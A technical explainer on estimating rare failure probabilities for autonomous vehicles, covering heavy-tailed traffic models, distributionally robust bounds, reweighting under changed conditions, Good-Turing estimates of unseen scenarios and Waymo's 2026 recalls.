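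The fitted exponent k varies widely across the data sets, from −0.015 to −0.809, although the paper presents the formula as a uniform law. The fitted curves at the two ends of this range are similar where data are plentiful, putting 1.9% and 0.9% of residuals above 5, respectively. But they put about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 600 above 20. In four of the 27 fits, the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, which cannot be literally true of a car with limited brakes and tyre grip. The formula describes moderately unusual driving better than it describes the extremes.

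Drawing a new, independent residual every 0.2 seconds also makes sustained lapses far too rare in the model. A driver who looks at a phone for two seconds, for example, makes the same mistake for ten steps in a row.

### Tuning traffic to crash statistics

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan modeled these lapses directly and adjusted their frequency until the simulated crashes matched real ones. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, they simulated Mcity, the university's test site with its own streets, signals and roundabouts. They started with standard models of how drivers follow one another and change lanes. These models were designed for crash-free traffic, so they added human errors. At every step, each simulated driver has a small chance of starting to overlook something nearby, such as another car or a red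 light, and the lapse lasts for some time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how they set the error rates. They first estimate A(k,i), how much error i contributes to crashes of type k at the current rates. If they multiply the rate of error i by a factor I(i), the predicted frequency of crash type k is

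R(k) = the sum, over all errors i, of A(k,i) × I(i).

An optimisation program then chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring these frequencies as close as possible to the real ones.

The formula assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors, which Liu and colleagues call a "simplifying but necessary" assumption. It fails when a crash requires two people to err at once. If a quarter of crashes are of this type, doubling every error rate multiplies crashes by 2.5 instead of 2. Liu and colleagues accept that proportionality holds only for small changes, so they rerun the simulation with the new rates, recalculate the factors, and repeat until the results stop changing. This makes the assumption much less harmful, because the final rates have to reproduce the crash statistics in the full simulation.

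The tuned traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. It also reproduced the mix of crash types and locations. But Liu and colleagues had used the same records to set the error rates, so the match mainly shows that the tuning worked. Predicting crashes in another city without further tuning would be a stronger test.

Adjusting a simulator to match crash statistics is not unusual. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier traffic model reached realistic collision rates only after its developers kept just a fraction of the collisions it generated.

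### A different driver in the same traffic

This traffic is meant to test automated cars, and traffic that matches human crash rates can still give the wrong rate for a car that drives differently. A crash usually happens when one driver makes an error and another fails to escape it. Human crash statistics show only the product of these two frequencies, so they can't tell us either one separately. The following table uses invented numbers.

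| Simulated traffic | Dangerous errors per million miles | Errors that a human fails to escape | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes for an automated car that fails to escape 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors, hard to escape | 30 | 10% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Many errors, easy to escape | 300 | 1% | 3 | 15 |

Both versions match the human crash rate exactly, but the automated car is twice as safe as a human driver in one and five times as dangerous in the other. Near misses would distinguish them, because the second version has ten times as many dangerous errors. The Michigan researchers checked crash types and locations, but they had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at Mcity.

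An automated car can also create situations that human drivers seldom face. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and found that it over-reacted to 81% of cars cutting in and followed other cars at unusually large distances. In two of the roundabout scenarios, it entered the merge point ahead of another car and then braked almost to a stop, and the other car hit it from behind in all six runs. According to the 2025 paper, the other car in these scripted tests keeps a constant speed whatever the tested car does, so a real driver might have avoided some of these collisions.

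In the tuned traffic, other cars respond to the automated car, but only as drivers would respond to a human-driven car. Real drivers might leave more room for a hesitant robotaxi, or overtake it impatiently. The search for failures also relies on human behaviour, because the importance sampler chooses which manoeuvres to make more frequent by estimating how likely each one would be to cause a crash if a human were driving. It therefore wouldn't increase the frequency of a manoeuvre that human drivers handle safely but that confuses the automated car.

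In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Even if the traffic model made this rate ten times too high, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver, so the conclusion that it is not ready for public roads would hold. For a car whose estimated rate was half the human one, a tenfold error could reverse the comparison with human drivers. The rate also omits perception failures, because Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of all road users.

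### How generative models lose the tail

A generative model trained on recorded traffic does not require choosing a simple family of curves, but the usual training methods give rare events very little weight. Suppose 1 scene in a million contains a certain kind of emergency stop, and the model makes it 100 times too rare. The average log-likelihood, a common measure of how well a model fits its training data, falls by less than four millionths. An improvement of 0.001 on ordinary scenes is nearly 300 times as large as that loss. If the recordings contain no such stop, leaving it out of the model slightly improves the average log-likelihood.

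The design of the model can also rule out heavy tails. A normalizing flow draws random noise, usually from a normal distribution, and passes it through a learned reversible function. Many designs limit how steep the function can be, which keeps training stable. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz. If its steepness never exceeds L, and it maps zero to zero, an output larger than x requires noise larger than x/L. Therefore

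P(|output| > x) ≤ P(|noise| > x/L),

and the output's tail can be no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation L. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the general theorem, which Jaini and co-authors proved in 2020: a Lipschitz function of a light-tailed variable is itself light-tailed.

To see what a heavy tail would require, suppose the chance that a quantity exceeds x is 1/x².

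| Chance of exceeding the output | Noise value with the same chance | Output needed | Natural logarithm of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 10,000 | 9.2 |

Between the first two rows, the output has to rise by about 870 for each unit of noise, and between the last two by about 10,500. If the slope keeps growing like this, it will eventually exceed any fixed limit. Physical quantities such as braking force have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't prove that a flow must fail on traffic data. But the function may still have to become very steep in a region where the model has seen almost no examples.

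One repair is to start from heavy-tailed noise, but this works less well when only some variables have heavy tails. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) points out that flows mix their variables, so they cannot faithfully preserve a different tail for each. Adding even a little of a heavy-tailed variable to a light-tailed one makes the sum heavy-tailed.

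*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) instead takes logarithms of the heavy-tailed variables before training and reverses the step afterwards. In the table, the logarithm has to rise by only 2.2 and then 2.7 for each unit of noise. This slope still increases, but slowly enough for an ordinary network to fit over the range a tester is likely to need.

Pachebat compared this method with three others on artificial data with known tails. For the heaviest tails, 2 to 14% of its runs failed badly, depending on the number of variables, compared with 8 to 59% for the other methods. Its median error in estimating the average of the worst 1% of values was 20 to 27%, compared with 42 to 88% for the others. These are clear improvements, but values in the worst 1% are still far more common than one-in-a-million events. Each model was trained on 10,000 examples, which contain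 only about ten values above the 99.9th percentile of each variable. Taking the logarithm makes a heavy tail easier to learn, but the model still has to extrapolate how quickly the tail falls beyond those ten values.

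## Can the failure probability be bounded when the distribution is only roughly known?

A fitted environment distribution is least reliable in the tail, where most failures happen, but it may still be close to the true distribution overall. Distributionally robust evaluation tries to use this closeness to bound the failure probability. The tester chooses a distance between distributions, defines an ambiguity set of all distributions within η of the fitted one, and reports the highest failure probability under any distribution in the set. If the set contains the true distribution, the reported probability is a valid upper bound for the given simulator and safety score.

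### The worst case within a Kullback-Leibler radius

A common choice of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let Q be an alternative to the fitted distribution P0, and let r(x) be Q's density at x divided by P0's. The divergence of Q from P0 is the average of ln r(X) when X is drawn from Q. It is zero if Q and P0 are the same. It is about 0.01 if they are normal distributions with the same mean and one standard deviation is 10% larger than the other.

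To find the worst case, suppose that Q raises the failure probability from p to q. The way to do this with the least divergence is to multiply the density of every failing condition by q/p and that of every safe condition by (1−q)/(1−p). Any unevenness within either group would add divergence without adding failures. A share q of the draws from this Q then has a log ratio of ln(q/p), and the rest have ln((1−q)/(1−p)). The highest failure probability within the radius is therefore the q above p that solves

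q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) = η.

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) derives a general equation of this kind for a class of distances. The tester can use it without further simulation because its only input from the simulator is p.

For a fitted failure probability of one in a million, the equation gives these results.

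| Radius η | Highest failure probability | Multiple of the fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10^−2 | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 × 10^−3 | 1,600 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 × 10^−4 | 230 |
| 0.0001 | 3.8 × 10^−5 | 38 |
| 0.000001 | 2.7 × 10^−6 | 2.7 |

A safer system hardly improves the bound. At a radius of 0.01, lowering the fitted p from one in a million to one in a billion only halves the worst-case failure probability, to 7.9 × 10^−4. This is because the divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over draws from Q. If Q makes a failure a thousand times more likely, each failure adds only ln 1,000, or about 7, to that average, and failures are a tiny share of the draws. Generative models lose rare events during training for the same reason.

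### How much data a small radius needs

Suppose a tester wants to guarantee that the true failure probability is at most twice the fitted one. Putting q = 2p into the equation gives, for small p,

η ≈ p(2 ln 2 − 1) ≈ 0.39p.

For a p of one in a million, the radius has to be below 3.9 × 10^−7.

The amount of data this takes can be estimated roughly, although the following is a back-of-envelope calculation and not a published result. By standard large-sample theory, fitting d parameters to n independent observations leaves an average divergence of about d/(2n) between the fitted distribution and the true one. Setting d/(2n) equal to 0.39p gives

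n ≈ 1.3d/p.

For a p of one in a million, that is 1.3 million observations with one parameter and 13 million with ten. By the rule of three, 1.5 million real runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that p is below 2 in a million. The robust bound therefore needs about as much data as direct testing, or more. Its one advantage is that observations of traffic or weather may be cheaper to collect than runs of the system under test.

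The calculation assumes that the true distribution belongs to the fitted family, that the observations are independent, and that n is large compared with d. It is also optimistic because it uses the average divergence. With one parameter, the radius needed to contain the true distribution 95% of the time is nearly four times as large.

If the assumed family is right, the tester doesn't need the ambiguity set, because an ordinary confidence interval is much tighter. In the crosswind example, 36,000 observations were enough to estimate p to within 10% if the wind was normally distributed, whereas a Kullback-Leibler set with the matching radius of 1/72,000 allows p to be 22 times the fitted value. If the family is wrong, a radius of d/(2n) is too small, and the formula gives no way to tell how much larger it should be.

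A different distance would not avoid the need for data. Suppose the true distribution matches the fitted one except that 1 situation in 100,000 is of a kind that always makes the system fail. There is a 37% chance that 100,000 observations include no such situation, and then no analysis of those observations could rule that kind out. With n observations, a bound much below 3/n must therefore rest on an assumption from outside the data. The methods below differ in what the tester must assume.

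### Rényi divergence

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, argue that Kullback-Leibler divergence controls too little. It limits only the average of ln r, whereas a bound on rare events needs control over the large values of r. They use Rényi divergence, which in its standard scaling is

D_α = (1/(α−1)) × ln(average of r(X)^(α−1) when X is drawn from Q),

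for an order α greater than 1. At order 5, a thousandfold increase in the density enters the average as 1,000^4, or a trillion, so a set with a small radius leaves little room for such increases. In this scaling, their bound for a single order becomes

q ≤ (p × e^D)^((α−1)/α),

where D is the radius. With a fitted p of one in a million and a radius near zero, this is about 1 in 1,000 at order 2 and 1 in 250,000 at order 10.

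For order 2 there is a sharper formula. This set is the same as one based on chi-squared divergence, the average of (r−1)² under P0. If δ is the limit on that average, the square-root bound of Engelke and Ivanovs (2016), in *Robust Bounds in Multivariate Extremes*, gives

q ≤ p + √(δp(1−p)).

Keeping q below 2p then requires a δ of about p. Fitting d parameters to n observations leaves a chi-squared divergence of roughly d/n, so the tester needs about d/p observations, nearly as many as before.

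As the order goes to infinity, the set becomes all distributions whose density ratio to the fitted model stays under a cap. If no condition is more than M times as likely as under the fitted model, then q is at most Mp. This bound is the easiest to explain, but Birrell and colleagues consider the cap untenable in many cases because it requires the true tail to fall at least as fast as the fitted one.

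Sets defined by a finite order of Rényi divergence also exclude some tails. If the fitted distribution is normal, any distribution with a power-law tail has infinite divergence from it at every order above 1, so no radius is large enough to include that distribution. This matters for driving behaviour, where the traffic data favoured a power law over a normal distribution. A tester who uses these sets should start from a fitted distribution whose tail is as heavy as the real one might plausibly be.

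Birrell and colleagues therefore let the tester specify how quickly large values of r become rare under the fitted model. The set then contains all distributions that are no more extreme, and the method bounds the result over that set. In their example, they fitted a gamma distribution to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, measured in charging cycles. Under this fit, the average of one divided by the lifetime, which they call the failure rate, was 0.00153. Very early failures dominate this average, but the data include few of them. By resampling the data and smoothing each sample, they estimated a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.074. They also assumed that large density ratios become rare as a power law, and obtained an upper bound of 0.00194, which is 27% above the fitted value.

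The 27% margin applies to an average, and the margin for a rare event is much larger. For an event with a fitted probability of one in a million, the same set gives a bound of about 1.4 × 10^−4, which is 140 times the fitted value. A plain Kullback-Leibler set with radius 0.074 would give 9 × 10^−3, so restricting the tail tightens the bound about 65-fold. The radius is the weakest part of the example. Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that none of the estimators they cite appears to apply rigorously to a continuous distribution with no upper limit, and they describe the choice of set as a modelling decision.

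### How fast the worst case falls

Birghila and colleagues show how quickly the bound falls as the dangerous threshold x moves further out, for fitted distributions with a power-law tail. If the fitted probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x⁴, the worst-case probability falls only as 1/x² with chi-squared divergence, and as 1/ln x with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is slower than any power law.

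With Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case probability at a radius of 0.01 stays at about 1.4% however extreme the event. This divergence has a fixed maximum, so even a small radius lets a fixed share of the probability move to arbitrarily extreme events. It is useless for bounding rare failures, although it may work well for comparing ordinary data.

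The measures so far only reweight conditions that the fitted model can already produce. If the model gives a condition zero probability, sets based on Kullback-Leibler or Rényi divergence leave it at zero. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so distributions in a set based on it can give probability to conditions that the model never produces.

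Moving a share q of the probability from ordinary values to a distant threshold x counts as a change of about qx, so a radius of δ allows a failure probability of about δ/x. Birghila and colleagues use a more general measure of change, based on the power x^s, and find a worst case of δ/x^s for large x. This formula doesn't depend on the fitted tail, so two fitted distributions whose failure probabilities differ a thousandfold would get nearly the same bound if the threshold is far enough out.

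Birghila and colleagues applied the method to 2,167 large Danish fire-insurance claims from 1980 to 1990. They fitted a generalized Pareto curve to the top 5% and set the Wasserstein radius to the measured distance between the fitted distribution and the data. They also built a set of distributions using Hellinger divergence, which behaves like Rényi divergence in the tail. Both worst cases were only slightly more pessimistic than the ordinary 95% confidence limits, which they took as a sign that the Pareto curve suited the data.

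Birghila and colleagues chose the order of the Hellinger set so that the worst-case tail matched the upper confidence limit for the fitted tail, so the agreement for that set is partly built in. The Wasserstein radius has a different weakness, because it measures the gap between the model and the recorded claims, which give little information about losses larger than any of them. Birghila and colleagues add that no data can determine the power s, although the bounds in their example changed little with it.

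### Assuming only the shape of the tail

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume only that the density curve is convex beyond some threshold, meaning that it falls ever more gently, so they need no fitted tail or radius. They point out that all the common families, including the normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions, have convex tails. The tester estimates three numbers at the threshold, where data are still plentiful: the share of the distribution beyond it, the height of the density, and how steeply the density is falling. An optimisation program then searches all convex tails that fit these numbers for the worst one.

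For the chance of exceeding a distant limit, the answer has a simple geometric form. Draw a straight line from the density at the threshold, falling at the measured slope until it reaches zero. A convex tail can't go below this line, so at least the area of the triangle under it must lie close to the threshold. The rest of the tail can lie arbitrarily far out, which gives

worst case = (share beyond the threshold) − (height)² / (2 × slope).

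For an exponential tail, the bound is exactly half the share of the data beyond the threshold. If 1% of the data lies beyond the threshold, the bound is 0.5%, whether the limit is moderately or extremely far away. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (Bai, Lam and Zhang, 2023) shows that for heavier tails the bound is more than half that share.

A higher threshold gives a lower bound but leaves fewer observations beyond it. For a bound of 2 in a million, only about 4 observations in a million could lie beyond the threshold. Collecting 100 of them, enough for a usable estimate of the height and slope, would take 25 million observations. If none of those 25 million exceeded the limit, the rule of three would give a bound of about 1 in 8 million without assuming any shape. Convexity alone is therefore a poor way to bound the chance of exceeding a distant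 limit. It is more useful for bounding the chance of landing in a particular interval, because a convex tail cannot have a lump there.

Bai and colleagues tighten the bound by adding constraints estimated from the observations beyond the threshold, such as a limit on their average. This limit prevents the worst-case distribution from having much probability far beyond the threshold. But it assumes that the true average is finite, which they note is not always appropriate.

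They tested the method on 200 artificial samples of 500 observations each, with the threshold at the 70th percentile. For each sample, they computed a 95% upper bound on the probability of landing between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, which is 0.5%. The table shows the average bound as a multiple of the true value.

| True distribution | No shape assumption | Density never rises | Density is convex |
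|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 14.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Lognormal | 16.6 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Pareto | 20.9 | 9.9 | 6.8 |

The bounds held in at least 99.5% of the samples, and the shape assumptions clearly tightened them. However, a sample of 500 contains an average of 2.5 observations in the target interval. An exact upper limit calculated only from the number of such observations in each sample would average about 2.8 times the true value, slightly better than the best result in the table. The experiment shows that the method is reliable, but the event was common enough to bound without it. Lam and Mottet say that their bounds can be over-pessimistic and suit small samples best.

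### Comparing the sets

The table compares the methods on a single hypothetical problem. A fitted normal distribution gives a failure probability of one in a million, with the failure limit 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. The true standard deviation is 10% larger, so the true failure probability is 7.8 in a million. For each distance, the table uses the smallest radius around the fitted distribution that includes the true one. The convex bound, which has no radius, assumes that the fitted distribution is exact below its top 1%.

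| Ambiguity set | Radius | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions with a standard deviation up to 10% larger | – | 7.8 × 10^−6 |
| Rényi, order 5 | 0.13 | 1.5 × 10^−5 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.023 | 1.5 × 10^−4 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.0097 | 1.5 × 10^−3 |
| Convex tail | – | 4.3 × 10^−3 |
| Wasserstein | 0.08 standard deviations | 3.2 × 10^−2 |

Every bound in the table is valid, but the highest is about 4,000 times the lowest. The tight bounds come from the sets that assume the most about the tail. For example, moving from order 2 to order 5 lowers the bound tenfold, but at order 5 a normal distribution with a standard deviation 12% larger than the fitted one has infinite divergence, so the set excludes it.

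### Are the bounds worth reporting?

Engelke and Ivanovs liken this kind of calculation to stress-testing the model against every plausible alternative. A tester who reports only the fitted p has in effect set the radius to zero, which is almost certainly wrong. An ambiguity set makes the assumption explicit, so a regulator can dispute it. The tester can also avoid defending one particular radius by reporting the largest radius at which the system would still meet its target.

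Working backwards from the target to the largest acceptable radius only helps if the distance closely reflects the failure probability, and Kullback-Leibler divergence reflects it poorly. If the target is 1 in 100,000 and the fitted p is one in a million, the largest acceptable radius is 1.4 × 10^−5. The normal distribution with the 10% larger standard deviation has a divergence about 700 times that radius, yet the system would meet the target under it.

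A more basic weakness is that the Kullback-Leibler and Rényi bounds depend on the system only through p. Two aircraft might each have a fitted failure probability of one in a million, but one fails in extreme crosswinds and the other has an electrical fault unrelated to the wind. If the wind's standard deviation is 10% larger than the engineers thought, the first aircraft's failure probability rises almost eightfold and the second's does not change. Both aircraft get the same bound, so the engineers cannot use it to tell which one is more sensitive to errors in the wind model.

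Engineers can get that information by varying the uncertain quantities. They might recalculate p with a standard deviation 10% larger, then with a heavier tail, then with stronger correlation between gusts. With importance sampling, they often need no new simulations, because they can reuse the saved runs and replace p0(x) in each weight with the new density. The saved runs must include enough of the conditions that the new density makes more common, or a few large weights will dominate the estimate. This approach covers only the errors someone thought to try. A divergence set also includes errors nobody listed, but for a rare failure, a bound that covers them all is usually too high to help with a decision.

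A bound is most informative when it stays below the target under assumptions the tester can defend on physical grounds, such as a maximum braking force. A bound above the target may reflect the width of the ambiguity set more than any danger in the system.

### When no distribution can be defended

Sometimes the data are too thin to justify even a rough distribution. The tester can then report a separate failure probability for each scenario and leave the frequencies open. Suppose that a car fails in 1 in 1,000 sharp cut-ins, 1 in 100 encounters with low sun, and 1 in a million ordinary situations. If the shares of the three scenarios are w1, w2 and w3, then

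p = 0.001 × w1 + 0.01 × w2 + 0.000001 × w3.

Whatever the shares, p cannot exceed the highest of the three rates, 1 in 100. That bound is too loose to be very useful, but rough limits on the shares tighten it. If cut-ins make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 situations, and low sun between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, then p is between 1.1 and 5.2 in 100,000. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about how often low sun occurs, so measuring that frequency would narrow it most.

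These results still require assumptions about what happens within each scenario. A cut-in can happen at many speeds and distances, and its failure rate depends on how often each combination occurs. The tester can divide the scenario more finely, or report the worst combination instead of an average. The formula also covers only the listed scenarios.

Comparing two systems can require even less knowledge of the distribution. If one version of the software fails no more often than another in every scenario, it is at least as safe under any mixture of those scenarios. If each version is better in some scenarios, the comparison depends only on the scenarios' relative frequencies. Suppose version A fails in 10 of 10,000 cut-ins and 100 of 10,000 encounters with low sun, while version B fails in 20 and 40, respectively. Version A is then safer if cut-ins are more than six times as common as low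 sun. An engineer may be able to tell whether they are without knowing how common either one is. Running both versions on identical situations also prevents one from looking better because it got easier ones.

Falsification needs no distribution, but it can still help put a lower bound on p if the tester describes the failure as a range of conditions instead of a single case. For example, the tester might find that the car always crashes when another vehicle cuts in less than eight metres ahead while braking hard. If traffic recordings show that this happens at least once every 50,000 kilometres, the car will crash at least that often in similar traffic. This bound can be enough to reject the car, even when nobody knows the rest of the distribution well enough to approve it.

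## What if conditions change or include cases nobody modelled?

An environment distribution that is accurate during testing can be wrong a year later. A robotaxi company may move into a rainier city, where situations it has already tested are more frequent. Other drivers may learn how its cars behave and start to drive differently around them. The cars may also meet a situation that the model gave zero probability. The company can often correct old test results for a change in the weather, but those results are much weaker evidence about new driver behaviour or unforeseen situations.

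### Reweighting old runs

When conditions change, a tester can reuse the old runs instead of doing new ones. Importance sampling weights each old run by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old. This assumes that the system fails as often in a given situation as before, so if it moves to a new city, rain there has to be like rain in the old one.

Say it rained in 5% of 100,000 old runs and will rain in 40% of runs in the new city. Each rainy run then gets a weight of 8 and each dry run a weight of 0.63. Uneven weights make the runs less informative, and the effective sample size measures the loss:

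n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here n_eff is about 28,000. If it had rained in only 0.1% of the old runs, each rainy run would have a weight of 400 and n_eff would be about 620.

For a rare failure, the tester should calculate n_eff from the failing runs alone, because the estimate's typical error is about 1/√n_eff. If 100 of the old runs failed, 10 of them in rain, n_eff is 28 and the typical error rises from 10% to 19%.

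Reweighting fails without warning where the old distribution put no samples. Suppose it snows in 2% of runs in the new city, it never snowed in the old runs, and nothing else differs. Every old run then gets a weight of 0.98. Because the weights are equal, n_eff is still 100,000, even though the estimate leaves out snow. The average weight is a better check. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.98, and the missing 0.02 is the share of the new conditions that the old runs never covered. This check doesn't work if the software rescales the weights to average 1.

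Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Reweighting the surface-street miles in Waymo's crash comparison cannot show how the cars handle a freeway.

### Drivers who react to the automated car

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares the gaps left by cars cutting in ahead of a Waymo and ahead of human drivers in the same recordings. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo (706 events) and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers (3,172 events). Among events at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

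It is less clear that these cut-ins are more dangerous. Gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), and the typical car cutting in was about 7 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo, so the gap was already widening. The measurements are also inconsistent, because the median of the smallest gap during the manoeuvre, 12.10 metres, is larger than the median gap at entry, which is impossible under the paper's definitions. The size of the effect is doubtful, but its direction agrees with earlier work. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) summarises a field test in which 18 people accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around an automated car. In another study it describes, drivers behaved differently only if they could see that the car was automated. A company that tests in unmarked cars and deploys marked ones would miss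 this reaction.

People's reactions also depend on the car's software. In a driving simulator, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, found that people responded differently to automated cars that yielded, cars that did not, and cars that adapted to them. Each software version then has its own P0, so a tester can't compare two versions under a single fixed P0. Suppose an update makes a car yield more readily, which halves the chance that a close cut-in ends in a crash. If drivers notice and cut in closely three times as often, these crashes rise by half, even though a test in unchanged simulated traffic would show them falling by half.

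Drivers may adapt further as automated cars become common. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that few methods model how human drivers and automated cars adapt to each other, and that no large data sets track this over time. A company can expand in stages and refit its model of other drivers to its own recordings at each stage, but those recordings always show how drivers reacted to the previous software and a smaller fleet.

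### Estimating the chance of an unseen case

No recording contains the situations that nobody has met, but the situations met only once give a clue to how common they are. Sort N cases into kinds, and let f1 be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is then about

f1/N.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which *STADS* (2018) says Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. It works because, if we set aside one of the N cases, its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind appeared exactly once. A share f1/N of the cases would therefore have been of a kind not seen in the others.

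If 40 kinds each appear exactly once in 1,000,000 drive segments, the estimate is 4 × 10^−5, or one segment in 25,000. If each segment is a mile long, a fleet that drives 17 million miles a month, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would meet an unseen kind about 680 times a month. Most of these encounters would probably end safely, so 4 × 10^−5 is an estimate of the most that unseen kinds could add to the failure probability.

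The estimate has sampling error. If another 20 kinds appeared twice, the usual large-sample formula, √(f1 + 2f2)/N, gives a typical error of 9 × 10^−6, or 22% of the estimate. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/N, which for a million segments means a typical error of 8 × 10^−4, or 20 times the estimate. However, the large-sample formula would give an error that large only if hundreds of thousands of kinds had appeared once or twice.

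*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) explains that the estimate is accurate in relative terms for heavy-tailed distributions, which have a great many rare kinds. It fails for some light-tailed distributions, where so few rare kinds remain to be seen that the number seen once is largely luck. Every other method fails for those distributions too. For driving, however, a heavy tail is the worse case. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the events that trigger failures follow a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any developer can afford.

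### What counts as a kind, and as a case

The analyst chooses the kinds, and that choice can produce almost any estimate. If every detail counts, each segment is its own kind and the estimate is 1. If "roadworks" is a single kind, the cars will have encountered it thousands of times and it adds nothing to f1, even if they have never encountered a closed ramp marked only by a sign. A sensible rule is to fix the kinds before looking at the data and make them fine enough that the car behaves similarly within each one.

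The estimate also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the next one. If seven cars pass the same odd lane closure in one night, that kind of case no longer counts as seen once, even though the fleet encountered it on only one occasion, so the estimate is too low. Grouping the data by city and day reduces this problem. If 200 kinds each appeared on only one of 1,000 city-days, the expected number of new kinds is about 0.2 per city-day.

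Software testers already use the Good-Turing estimate. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and can sort them by the behaviour they trigger. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has yet caused an error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, because an error would be a new kind of behaviour. The bound applies to the fuzzer's inputs, which may look nothing like those of real users.

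Developers of driving systems need this kind of calculation because the international standard ISO 21448 calls for them to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). Only hazardous unknowns matter for that purpose, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version of the estimate that counts only "interesting" kinds seen once. If 3 of the 40 kinds were hazardous, the estimated chance of meeting an unseen hazardous kind would be about 3 in a million per segment, though with a count of only 3, the true chance could be several times higher or lower.

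A kind seen only twice is also poorly tested. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to all kinds seen fewer than a chosen number of times. By the standard Good-Turing formula, the total probability of kinds seen fewer than five times is about (f1 + 2f2 + 3f3 + 4f4 + 5f5)/N. If f1 to f5 are 40, 20, 13, 10 and 8, this is 2 × 10^−4, five times the probability of unseen kinds alone.

### Closed freeways and a flooded road

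Waymo's 2026 recalls give examples of such cases. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes 13 occasions when the company's cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to the filing, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and all those capable of driverless operation had new software by 29 June.

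*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. It also reports that three more cars were in coned-off lanes a few days after a software update on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a further recall followed, covering all 4,488 driverless vehicles.

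Roadworks are a known hazard, but the tests seem to have missed particular combinations, such as a row of cones together with another hazard that the software ranked higher. Each repair left other combinations unaddressed. The 13 incidents in the first filing fell on only three dates, so an analyst who treated them as independent would overstate how much the company had learned about closures.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a second example, in which an empty Waymo came to floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on. This recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

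### Searching for unknown combinations

Engineers can use a simulator to look for dangerous combinations before the cars meet them. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a simulator, from the same Michigan group that tuned its simulated traffic to crash statistics. Its designers define "adversities", each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car moving at least 5 metres per second slower has a small probability of failing to react and hitting it.

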